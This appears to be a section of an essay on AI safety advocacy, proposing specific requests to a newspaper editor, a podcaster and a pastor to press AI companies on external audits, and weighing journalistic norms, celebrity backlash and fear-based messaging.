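1. To Joe Kahn, the executive editor of the *New York Times*: "By 31 January 2027, publish the name of the external auditor at each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord, or report that the company would not give one."
2. To Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast features long interviews with AI executives: "By 28 February 2027, invite Mark Zuckerberg to an interview, ask whether Meta will make each new frontier model wait 14 days before it helps to build the next, and publish his answer or the fact that he declined."
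3. To Samuel Rodriguez, an evangelical pastor who leads a network of Hispanic churches: "By 31 January 2027, publish a letter to pastors in Jay Obernolte's congressional district. Ask them to invite their members to phone his office in the week of 14 February and tell him they want outside audits in the FRONTIER Act."

Kahn can assign a reporter without anyone else's permission, and the work might take a week. The accord promises an external auditor, so each chief executive has to either name one or explain why not. This is the closest of the three to Piper's story. It would be less effective if all six companies replied that they were still choosing, so the reporter should also ask by what date they will decide.

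Patel cannot make Zuckerberg give an interview, but he can ask questions that are harder to evade. "How worried are you about AI?" lets an executive give a speech, while a question about a 14-day wait has a yes or no answer that people can check later. In 2023 Altman told a Bloomberg interviewer that the board could fire him and that this was important. The board did fire him a few months later, and his return within days showed how weak that assurance was. Executives may choose friendlier hosts if Patel's questions become too uncomfortable, so he should probably ask only one of this kind in each interview.

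Rodriguez is already interested in the subject, since he and another pastor, Johnnie Moore, wrote to Trump about the dangers of AI in 2025. He cannot order other pastors to take part, but he can publish the letter. Obernolte is worth calling because he is the bill's Republican co-author and has not accepted the audits. If 20 churches with 200 members each took part and one member in 20 phoned, his office would get 200 calls. By comparison, a singer with 10 million American followers would have about 23,000 in an average congressional district, and if one in 1,000 phoned, the office would get 23.

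Those response rates are invented, and the experiments on phone calls to state legislators had mixed results, so 200 calls might change nothing. American tax law also limits how much churches can lobby. A single week of calls should be well within the limit, but the pastors would want to check with a lawyer.

### Should journalists campaign?

Many editors would object to taking requests from people who want to change policy. Readers trust a newspaper partly because they think it would print facts that hurt its own side. A newsroom that campaigned for a ban on superintelligence would find it harder to convince sceptics when it next reported an accident. King and colleagues add another reason for restraint: a few outlets could tilt a national discussion towards their own opinion.

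The request to Kahn is compatible with these norms as long as he would also publish a reassuring answer, such as that all six companies have appointed good auditors. Kahn should be wary of an adviser who would be disappointed by that story, because that adviser is looking for an ally. Kahn would also have to tell readers that his newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. Other publishers have the opposite conflict of interest. Vox's parent company, for example, announced a licensing deal with OpenAI less than two weeks after Piper's first story.

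Piper was open about her own view, counting herself among people who "care deeply about ensuring that AI really does go well". She also asked the company for comment, as reporters ordinarily do, and its reply contained the first promise not to take anyone's shares. An opinion columnist has more freedom than a news reporter to say what should happen next, but the facts in a column need the same checking.

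### Can celebrities make things worse?

Garthwaite and Moore cite an experiment in Pennsylvania by Kevin Arceneaux and Robin Kolodny, who arranged for voters to hear that a liberal group had endorsed two Democratic candidates. The news made Republicans less likely to vote for the candidates. Winfrey's endorsement may have put some people off too, but the study of it could measure only the net effect.

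This matters more for AI than it did for Obama, who needed only Democrats to win his primary. A safety bill in the next Senate needs votes from at least four Republicans. A celebrity whom Republicans dislike could win over thousands of Democrats, whose senators mostly support regulation already, and still lower the bill's chances. The Future of Life Institute reduced this danger by recruiting Bannon as well as Rice, but a voter may hear about only one of them. It is safer to find out whose votes a bill still needs before choosing a messenger, so an evangelical pastor is a better person to ask for help persuading Obernolte than most film stars.

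### Alarm and fatalism

People who hear that AI might kill everyone may decide that nothing can be done. Research on frightening messages offers some reassurance. *Appealing to Fear* (Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 papers, mostly about health, and found that such messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. It found no conditions in which the messages backfired, and they worked better when they included a statement that people could do something about the danger.

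The danger of fatalism may be greater for AI than these studies suggest, because a smoker can quit, but nobody can protect their family from a badly trained AI model by changing their own habits. Exaggerating what one person can do would be dishonest, and many viewers would notice. A broadcaster can still report the danger without playing it down, and then say who will make the next decision, when, and how a viewer could reach them beforehand.
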